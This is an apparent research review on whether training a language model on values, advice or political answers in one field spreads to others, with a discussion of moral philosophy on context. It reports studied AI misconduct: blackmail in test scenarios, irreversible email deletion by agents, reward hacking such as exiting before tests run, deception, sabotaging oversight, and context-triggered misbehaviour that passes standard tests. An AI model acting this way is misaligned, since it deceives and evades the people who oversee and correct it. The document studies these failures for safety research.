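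The blackmail scenario has become less useful as a test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), several newer models already refused to blackmail anyone in it, so the method under study had almost nothing to improve. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but found other concerning behaviour when it explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and deployments. A model with a failure rate near zero on three familiar tests may therefore still fail seriously elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models and note that their methods may work differently with another company's models and training.

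### Evidence from outside Anthropic

As of late 2026, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the advice experiment, though several studies are relevant to parts of it.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fits the finding that right actions alone teach a model little. It describes versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on invented episodes of tool use. Filtering the harmful actions out of the training data didn't meaningfully reduce how often the model leaked information in a later test. The study can't show much about blackmail, because the rate was below 3% in every version.

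*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the documents and stories. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high. The models were then given written scenarios with a good and a bad action to choose between. They chose the bad action in 9% of cases, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents.

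The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like the one in each of those questions, so the result is close to training on the test. The result on their second set of questions is more convincing, because the rate fell from 40% to 6% without any matching documents. The benefit also persisted after later training on conversations and preference pairs. On the first set of questions, with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the rate was 9% for the model trained on the documents and 34% for the one that wasn't. But all of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers can differ greatly from its conduct, as they did with Mythos 5.

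Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found such a divergence after training on documents. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored during training, for instance by making a program exit before any tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Using a prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this, apparently because the model no longer associates hacking with being bad. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

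The model adopted this view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the model trained without them.

The documents carried a different message from Anthropic's, and the later training actively taught the model to cheat, so this isn't a replication of Anthropic's result. Jose and Stastny also cite two other sceptical studies from 2026. Korbak and colleagues found that the benefits of similar document training often disappeared after further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests. Khursheed and colleagues found no improvement from adding documents to training on conversations about a constitution.

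Documents did steer later behaviour in one of Jose and Stastny's experiments. When the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that learned to hack also adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents create new associations more reliably than they override old ones. If so, stories about admirable AIs may work well when a model has few expectations about how to act, but less well when it has already learned that wrongdoing is rewarded.

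## How far does training on one value or one field spread?

Some researchers have trained models on a single value, or on examples from a single field such as medicine or finance, and measured what else changed.

### One value at a time

The largest such experiment is Liu and colleagues' *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, which used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Most of these concern how a chatbot should answer people, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and offering useful medical information instead of just sending people to a doctor. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of each of four models on good replies and another on preference pairs.

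The preference pairs covered only 49 of the 66 values. The researchers dropped the other 17 because the six public datasets they searched contained too few examples of them. They found 275,377 pairs in which one answer clearly fitted at least one value better, and used 196,000 of these, each for only one value.

To test the models, they generated 11,188 scenarios, each of which forces a choice between two values. In one, a gardener demands a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, although the advice online conflicts. Another model scored how well each choice fitted a given value. Let $a$ be the average score for that value before training, and $a'$ the average after training on a different value. The effect of the second value on the first is

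$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, $G$ is +0.25, because the gain is a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives a $G$ of −0.25, because the loss is a quarter of the starting score.

For the value used in training, $G$ averaged 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and the training method. The side effects on other values were smaller but still substantial. In Qwen-3-8B trained on preference pairs, $G$ averaged 0.33 for the intended value and 0.18 in absolute value for the others. The worst single result was −0.79. Some of this damage is built into the test, because a choice in favour of one value counts against the opposing value, so no model can improve on every value.

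The similarity of two values' descriptions is a poor predictor of how training on one will affect the other. Its correlation with the measured effects was only 0.05. Descriptions could mislead when two values share a topic but call for different behavior. For example, one value on the list is admitting uncertainty, and another is not hedging about well-established facts. Both are about confidence, but training on one could well work against the other.

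The model's activations predicted the effects better. For each value, the researchers calculated the direction in activation space from answers that opposed it to answers that supported it. The similarity between these directions had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. The highest possible correlation was 0.89, because each pair of values has only one similarity score, whereas training on honesty might affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. The observed correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, which may be enough to flag a risky combination of values but not to forecast what a particular dataset will do.

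Liu and colleagues also used activations to sort 266 values that Claude expresses in conversations into four groups:

- *attunement*, which covers healthy relationships and emotional growth
- *rigor*, which covers careful reasoning and good work
- *stewardship*, which covers society and third parties
- *integrity*, which covers honesty and professional norms.

When they used this scheme to group the values they had trained on, values in the same group tended to have similar side effects, more so than under two existing schemes. In an experiment they cite, by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), training on one good value harmed others. Models trained to be warmer became less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear.

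In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the model's values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on values with similar directions held up better, with a correlation of 0.43. So the values a developer combines may affect how firmly a model holds any of them.

Different models trained by the same method had similar patterns of side effects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. The patterns were less similar between the two methods (0.58 to 0.69), even in the same model. The methods also used different examples, since the preference pairs came from public datasets, while the good replies answered synthetic questions from 100 kinds of conversation per value. The source of the examples may therefore matter more than the model, but because the examples and the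 method changed together, their effects can't be separated.

None of this work deliberately varies the setting. An earlier *may research note* from the same project leaves the question of whether training spreads across environments for later work, and gives a reason to worry about it. Models often learn in chats to hold back when they aren't sure an action is safe, yet they have irreversibly deleted emails when acting as agents.

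### Bad advice in one field

In the best-known case of unexpected spread, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), on questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on narrow misconduct leads to misconduct in unrelated areas.

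In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field matters by using bad advice from eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field and answered each question correctly, in an obviously wrong way and in a subtly wrong way. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 other questions. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

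The damage from training on wrong answers spread to a similar degree for all eight fields, and correct answers didn't have this effect. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. Insecure code did less damage than bad advice. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data and to the model's tendency to reply with more code.

This comes closer than most experiments to varying the source setting, because the field changes while the kind of misconduct stays the same. The result suggests that the field hardly matters. But one model wrote all the bad advice in much the same way, so the datasets may share a style as well as a kind of misconduct. In addition, about a fifth of the test questions concerned health, so the model trained on bad health advice was partly tested on its own field.

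Turner and colleagues (2025) built three more datasets, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests one model trained to misbehave in each field on 168 questions from outside all three. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Because each field had only one model, the higher figure for finance could easily be due to chance in that training run.

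Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 13 datasets and eight open models, all trained and tested the same way. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct and left out items from the same field as the training data. For example, a request for malware doesn't count as spread for a model trained on insecure code. Their score is the upper half of the formula for $G$, applied to misconduct, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

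| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

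For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on good answers to the same questions. Those models showed almost no rise in misconduct, so the damage came from the answers rather than the topic.

The models differed greatly in how much they changed, and size doesn't explain the differences. The two newest models changed least, but Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. The deception items pressure a model to deny something it has been told is true, and the models often did so even before fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral changed much more, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

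Which field looks worst also depends on the questions used to test the model. Insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most studies use, although training on it had raised discrimination by 0.18. Bad financial advice scored higher than sycophancy data on those questions, but the sycophancy data caused more than twice as much damage across the eight behaviours. The two measures rank 21% of all pairs of datasets in opposite orders.

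### When does the effect stay narrow?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching. The code was just as insecure, but the request made it acceptable to write. What spreads seems to depend on what an answer implies about whoever gives it.

Good examples can also contain or reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues found that the spread of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers in a mixed dataset. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. They also found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

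A narrow effect may also be hard to detect. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some remedies left models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular contextual trigger. In effect, such a model has learned a norm of misconduct that applies only in some contexts. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* studies this by attaching a trigger to the harmful examples, then rewording it to test whether the model responds to its meaning or its exact words. Similarly, if the bad examples all came from offices, a model might behave well in every test except one set in an office.

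Researchers have also tried to prevent the spread during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, constrains the internal features thought to cause the spread while a model trains on bad advice about finance and other subjects. Domingues and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such defences reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it.

### Political opinions

Political views also spread, even when the training examples aren't harmful. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) trained a model on left- or right-leaning answers about one topic, then measured how far its answers moved on that topic and on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) report that the shift carried over to other topics, and show that much milder data can have the same effect.

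Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. The answers leaned left, leaned right or were balanced, and never mentioned parties or politicians. Another model then rated the political lean of GPT-4.1's replies on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the right-leaning answers moved these replies 0.186 to the right on average, and training on the left-leaning answers moved them 0.168 to the left. The balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so "balanced" here means balanced by the researchers' standard rather than the model's. Gemma-3, a smaller open model, shifted less in the same directions, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

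A second dataset is more relevant to everyday settings. It contained 50 answers about workplace matters such as hiring, performance reviews and conflicts between colleagues, written in the style of a human-resources consultant. The answers tended to explain individual problems by systemic causes. Training on them moved the model's opinions on subjects far outside the workplace 0.152 to the left, about 90% as far as training on left-leaning economics did. But the researchers didn't compare this with training on neutral workplace advice, so the result shows the effect of this particular outlook on work, not of workplace examples in general. The tests also mostly measured opinions and tastes rather than judgments of people's conduct.

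When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, about half of the leftward shift remained, and it was still significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift remained significant on only two.

### What kind of character gives such answers?

The leading explanation is that a model infers what kind of character would give the answers it is trained on, then acts as that character everywhere. A model first trains on text by and about all kinds of people. According to the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues (2026), it learns to imitate many characters at this stage, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on bad medical advice might then select a different character.

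A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why a few examples could be enough. Suppose a model treats a malicious adviser as 1,000 times less likely than a careful one. The malicious adviser gives harmful answers half the time, and the careful one gives them 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid n \text{ bad answers})}{P(\text{careful} \mid n \text{ bad answers})} = \frac{1}{1000} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)^{n}$$

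After two bad answers the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the malicious adviser, and after three they are 125 to 1. The calculation is the same whether the advice was about medicine or cars. When a teacher asks for insecure code, a careful assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the ratio in brackets is about 1 and the odds don't change. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning performs this calculation, but it reproduces both findings.

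Under this explanation, a model trained on harmful medical advice takes on the character of a general villain because people who give such advice but are scrupulous about everything else are presumably rare in the training text. But ordinary people follow a local norm such as "parents may keep secrets from young children" at home and not at the office, so a model could learn that norm without changing its character.

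Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, in this case about 2.1 million. They picked out the features that became more active after training on wrong answers and used steering to test which of them affected behaviour. A feature they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice also wrote in their reasoning about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

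In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the texts most closely linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Tone affects how far the training spreads, as this explanation predicts. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the academic economics answers in an ordinary chatbot's voice but kept the content, the effect on other subjects weakened. The chatbot's voice suggests the assistant the model already plays, rather than the particular sort of person an academic voice may suggest.

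*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow training just wears away a model's earlier training in good behaviour. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this when they repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The effects of bad advice spread about as far as in the normal version. Erosion also doesn't explain why training on left- or right-leaning economics moves a model in the matching political direction.

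Training on right-leaning economics made GPT-4.1 more extreme in both directions on questions designed to draw out extreme views. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the right-wing questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the left-wing ones. This looks more like a general loss of restraint than a consistent conservative character, which shouldn't become more open to revolution.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) is sceptical of explanations based on internal features, partly because researchers define those features subjectively. It investigates whether the model already treats the training data and the supposedly unrelated test questions as similar before fine-tuning. If it does, the spread is ordinary transfer between similar examples. This explanation would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that activations predict side effects much better than descriptions do. It is also hard to separate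 from the character explanation, since a model could treat two texts as similar because the same kind of person would write both.

Graham and colleagues mention another possibility, from Minegishi and colleagues (2026). A model represents more features than it has room to keep separate, so strengthening one also strengthens others that overlap with it.

Some spread seems to have nothing to do with character. The models trained on right-leaning economics more often chose to turn right at a fork in the road, and those trained on left-leaning economics more often turned left. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested the hypothesis that a copy of Qwen2.5-32B trained to support coastal teams would become more liberal and one trained to support southern teams more conservative. Both copies gave less consistent answers to nine political questions,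 but on most questions their answers were similar, with no clear lean either way.

### Do good examples spread as readily as bad ones?

The advice conversations that made Claude less likely to blackmail suggest that good conduct can spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tested this with examples from a single field. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded good conduct in them. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of compute.

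The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a test of general misalignment improved only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded good conduct in many fields other than health and science, and the model still improved on health questions.

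More realistic conversations alone don't explain the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from many fields but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they chose improved significantly. Greater caution explains only part of the gains. The model rewarded for good conduct in many fields refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9%, compared with 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that both models answered.

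This is the best evidence so far that a model can apply a moral lesson outside the field where it learned it. The values taught here, honesty and caution about irreversible harm, are meant to apply everywhere, so a model that carries them from medicine to coding is doing what it should. The experiment doesn't test whether a norm specific to medicine, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality, would stay within medicine. It also includes no model trained only on law or only on education, so we can't tell whether lessons from health spread unusually well.

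These gains are hard to compare with emergent misalignment because the training methods and amounts of data differ, and because a model that already behaves well has less room to improve than to get worse. The food-safety experiment by Graham and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety, with either accurate or pseudoscientific answers, then rated its credulity on other subjects from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula for $G$ to their published figures.

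| Subject | Before | After accurate answers | After pseudoscience | $G$, accurate | $G$, pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.98 | −0.50 | +0.98 |
| Parenting | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.75 | +0.90 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.93 | −0.75 | +0.92 |
| Neutral questions | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.79 | +0.89 |

Training on the bad answers changed the model far more in absolute terms. Relative to how much change was possible, the effect of the good answers also spread widely, and training on food alone made the model more scientific about parenting and hiring. But the ratings may partly reflect tone, because the neutral questions in the last row, which Graham and colleagues included as a control that shouldn't move, moved as much as the rest. The pseudoscience model also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so it was damaged in other ways too.

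Good training may also limit how far later bad training spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. One had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded good conduct, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Both got worse by similar amounts on a test of medical answers (0.31 and 0.35), but on a test of general misalignment the first lost only 0.08 while the second lost 0.36. Because the second model had no reinforcement learning at all, the difference may be due to reinforcement learning in general and not to the good examples used in it.

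## When should a verdict change with the setting, and do models get this right?

The honesty and caution that OpenAI's health training taught carried over to other fields, as its developers had hoped. But it would be a mistake for a model to learn a doctor's duty of confidentiality and then advise an office worker to keep quiet about a colleague's theft. To tell which lessons should carry over, we need some idea of when the setting should change a verdict.

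Most philosophers accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). So anyone who would report a thieving colleague but not a thieving brother has to point to a relevant difference between the two cases. Philosophers disagree about how such differences affect the verdict.

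### The same principles everywhere

*Generalists* think that morality is best understood through principles. Kantians and utilitarians are both generalists, although they disagree about which principles are correct. On this view, the setting matters only because it changes the facts. Stealing from elderly parents may do more harm than stealing from a large company, and we may owe a brother more patience than a colleague, but the same principles apply in every case.

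A principle such as "don't break promises" can be strict, meaning that breaking a promise is always wrong, or weak, meaning that breaking a promise always counts against an act but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a reason to prefer the weak reading. Strict principles leave no room for real moral conflict, because if two of them give opposite answers in a single case, one must be false.

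Perhaps the best argument for generalism is that people can judge cases they have never met before. They notice ordinary facts, such as that someone lied or got hurt, and use them to reach a verdict. To do this, they must have some grasp of how such facts are connected with wrongness, and principles describe those connections.

Opponents reply that people can have this grasp without having a rule. Competent English speakers understand "and" in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder", and "And what do you think you're doing?" without working out each use from one core meaning. They know a range of things the word can do, which prepares them for new uses.

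If generalists are right, developers should spread value examples over many settings, so that only the morally relevant facts reliably correlate with the label. Two versions of a story should get the same label whenever those facts are the same. But a model's practical advice can still vary with the setting. Utilitarians often distinguish a principle that explains why acts are right from the rules people should follow day to day. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. Similarly, "talk to him first" could be a good rule for families and a bad one for banks, even if the same principle explains both cases.

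### The same fact can count both ways

*Particularists* deny that moral judgment depends on principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended an especially radical version, which rests on *holism*, the claim that a fact may count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason not to. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the point is to protest against the law.

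The difference between holism and weak principles is easy to see in a formula. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a case has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If each feature always counts the same way, the case for an act is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

with a fixed weight $w_i$ for each feature. A holist thinks that $w_i$ itself depends on the other features. That the thief is your brother may count against reporting him. If the rest of the family is afraid of him, it may be the very reason why reporting him falls to you.

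Generalists can answer by making the principle more precise. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the familiar example that hurting people is wrong except in self-defence. With enough exceptions built in, a principle might hold in every case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes one particularist response, that brilliant philosophers have searched for true principles throughout history without finding any that command wide agreement. This isn't decisive, since philosophers also disagree about plenty of individual cases. It is also hard to think of a case in which an animal's pain would count in favour of causing it. Holists can accept that a few considerations always count the same way, since they deny only that morality needs such considerations.

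A model needs more from its training data if particularism is true. If each of 20 yes-or-no features has a fixed weight, the model has 20 weights to learn. If every weight could depend on all the other features, there could be a separate answer for each of $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Particularists don't think morality is that chaotic, since experience would then be useless. But they would expect a model to learn little from bare rules like those in Social Chemistry 101, and more from full cases, especially pairs in which the same fact counts in opposite directions. They would also distrust local norms, because "Employees should report theft to their employer" is still a rule, and it can fail within an office just as a universal principle can fail across settings.

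### Duties that come with a role

According to *role morality*, people have some duties because of the position they hold. A defence lawyer whose client confesses to a crime should normally keep the confession secret and still defend the client, while a neighbour who hears the same confession may have good reason to call the police. The argument for such duties is that everyone benefits from them. Without confidentiality, patients wouldn't tell doctors embarrassing facts, and defendants wouldn't be honest with their lawyers.

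However, conduct isn't justified just because people in a role accept it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people once considered the conduct involved in slavery appropriate. They also cite Babcock and colleagues (2017), who found that women volunteer for, and are asked to do, necessary but poorly rewarded tasks more often than men. Office examples could easily teach a model the norm that women should do these tasks, along with good norms.

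So a role's duties need some justification from outside the role, which brings role morality closer to generalism. "Anyone who is a doctor should keep their patients' secrets" can be a universal principle, even though it applies only to doctors.

A training example has to make clear in what capacity a person is acting, because a setting label such as "medicine" or "work" isn't enough. If the narrator of the theft story is the company's auditor, she probably has to report the thief even if he is her brother, but a cousin who hears about it at dinner may not have to. If everyone who keeps a secret in the medical examples is a doctor, a model can't learn from them whether the duty belongs to doctors, to everyone in a hospital, or to everyone.

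### Which role does a chatbot have?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to AI systems themselves. It argues that developers should align a system with the norms suited to its social role, as negotiated by the people affected. In the paper's view, preference training already comes close to this, because raters comparing two replies mostly answer a narrow question, such as which reply follows the instructions better, rather than report what they want for themselves. The paper therefore expects a reward model trained on such answers to be a reasonable guide within its own context but unlikely to generalise beyond it. This prediction rests on argument rather than experiment, and the gains from health training suggest that at least some values generalise further.

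One remedy they discuss is to score an answer separately on each of several values and let the context set the weights:

$$R(\text{answer}, \text{context}) = \sum_k w_k(\text{context}) \, r_k(\text{answer})$$

Here $r_k$ might measure honesty or warmth, and $w_k$ is how much that value matters in the context. The user could choose the context by selecting a mode, or a developer could set it in the system prompt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a combination of several narrow solutions. They would rather train a general assistant towards the ideal of a good assistant, which includes not assuming that someone's preferences in one context also hold in another.

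Leibo and colleagues go further and argue against looking for one standard of conduct for all uses. They think it would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that is meant to suit everyone but satisfies no one. They imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same underlying model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. By opening the comedy app, the user accepts jokes that would be out of place in the technical support app.

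A general-purpose chatbot usually has no such icon, and its role can change in the middle of a conversation. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss personal matters and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This reply would be badly wrong from a mental health screener, but it might be a sensible way for a maths tutor to keep to the subject. A rater who sees only the two messages has no good way to label the reply.

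Human examples may also be poor guides to an AI's duties. Earp and colleagues note that AI systems don't get tired and probably have no conscious experience, and that a company stands between the system and the user. A friend can reasonably say they are too exhausted to talk tonight, but a model that picked up this excuse from stories about friendship would be applying a human norm without the reason for it.

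Nobody knows yet how far people want human norms to carry over to AI. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) propose to find out by adapting the earlier research on human relationships. Participants would rate, for example, how important it is for a human or an AI teacher to encourage a student, and the researchers would test whether these expectations predict other people's moral judgments. The paper is a research plan and has no results.

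### Changing one detail of a dilemma

The most systematic test of whether models change their verdicts as people do is *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, by Sauter and Schirmer. They started from dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. With the help of GPT-4o, they wrote up to three variations of each:

- *explicit benefit*, which spells out the good the rule-breaking would do ("to prevent greater loss of life")
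- *vivid harm*, which describes the victims' suffering, for instance their terrified screams
- *relationship*, which replaces strangers with people close to the narrator, so that the hostages become "your family".

The final dataset has 302 dilemmas, with 269 explicit-benefit variations, 138 vivid-harm variations and 178 relationship variations. The two available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes stay the same. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with different question formats and both orders of the answers. The measure of change, called the contextual preference shift, is

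$$\text{CPS} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{variation}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{base case})$$

If a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 12 of 60 answers to the base case and in 18 of 60 when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

In the base cases, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were stricter in the base cases shifted about as much as the others. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI shifted less than their older ones, while newer open models, such as those in the Llama and DeepSeek families, shifted more than older open models.

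On average, the models' verdicts shifted most when the benefit was explicit and least when the relationship changed. In a survey of 132 people, the order was reversed, with average shifts of 0.122 for relationships, 0.105 for vivid harm and 0.083 for explicit benefits. But the survey covered only 20 of the dilemmas, and a difference of about 0.04 between two averages could be chance.

Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the models that agreed with people on the base cases shifted on the same dilemmas as people. To measure agreement, they sorted each answer into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "unclear", so guessing would score about a third. The last three columns show the correlation between a model's shifts and people's. The six models are those from each provider that were closest to people.

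| Model | Agreement on base cases | Explicit benefit | Vivid harm | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people on only seven of the 20 base cases, yet it had the highest correlations for explicit benefit and vivid harm. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gives the right verdicts will also change them when it should. The individual correlations are less reliable, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. Only three of the 18 do, none of them for relationships.

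The study also had no control that added a morally irrelevant detail. All three variations gave more reason to break the rule, so a model that became a little less strict with any added text would look sensitive to context.

The explicit-benefit and vivid-harm variations were meant to draw attention to the facts without changing them. A generalist might therefore say that neither should change the verdict, and that people and models are making the same mistake. Changing the relationship is different, because many people think that we owe more to our own families. If they are right, the models' verdicts changed least in response to the only variation that gives a moral reason for a change.

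### Reporting a stranger, a friend or a brother

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses cases much like this report's theft example. In each, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance (such as a colleague or neighbour), a friend or a relative. The crime is assault, fraud or burglary, at one of four levels of severity. For each case, the researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

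When asked what was right, the models favoured reporting the offender in more than 90% of cases on average, and the relationship to the offender made little difference. Their own decisions favoured reporting at nearly the same rate, also above 90%. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when they were close to the offender. In their explanations, the models mentioned loyalty more when they predicted what people do, and fairness more when they favoured reporting.

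So these models chose what they called right, but they expected people to act differently. (Their choices were only answers to a question, so this doesn't contradict the cases in which agents acted against their own judgment.) The models evidently had information about how relationships affect people's behaviour, but it barely changed their verdicts.

That may be proper. People may shield a brother who has beaten someone badly and still know that they shouldn't. To show that the models' verdicts are wrong, a researcher would have to ask people what is right, not what they would do. In a small check, four annotators judged whether 80 of the cases should be reported, but the researchers used these answers to assess the models' predictions of what people do.

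The researchers argue that verdicts that give so little weight to loyalty may reflect one culture's view. They cite Varshney (2024), who wants AI alignment to include *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea in Indian philosophy that some duties are specific to a person's context. A model that follows this idea might judge a son's silence differently from a stranger's.

The study varied the relationship with the offender, while Sauter and Schirmer varied the relationship with the people at risk. Neither varied the setting itself, and the relationship doesn't determine the setting. For example, a burglary by a colleague may have nothing to do with work.

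### Advice on careers and friendships

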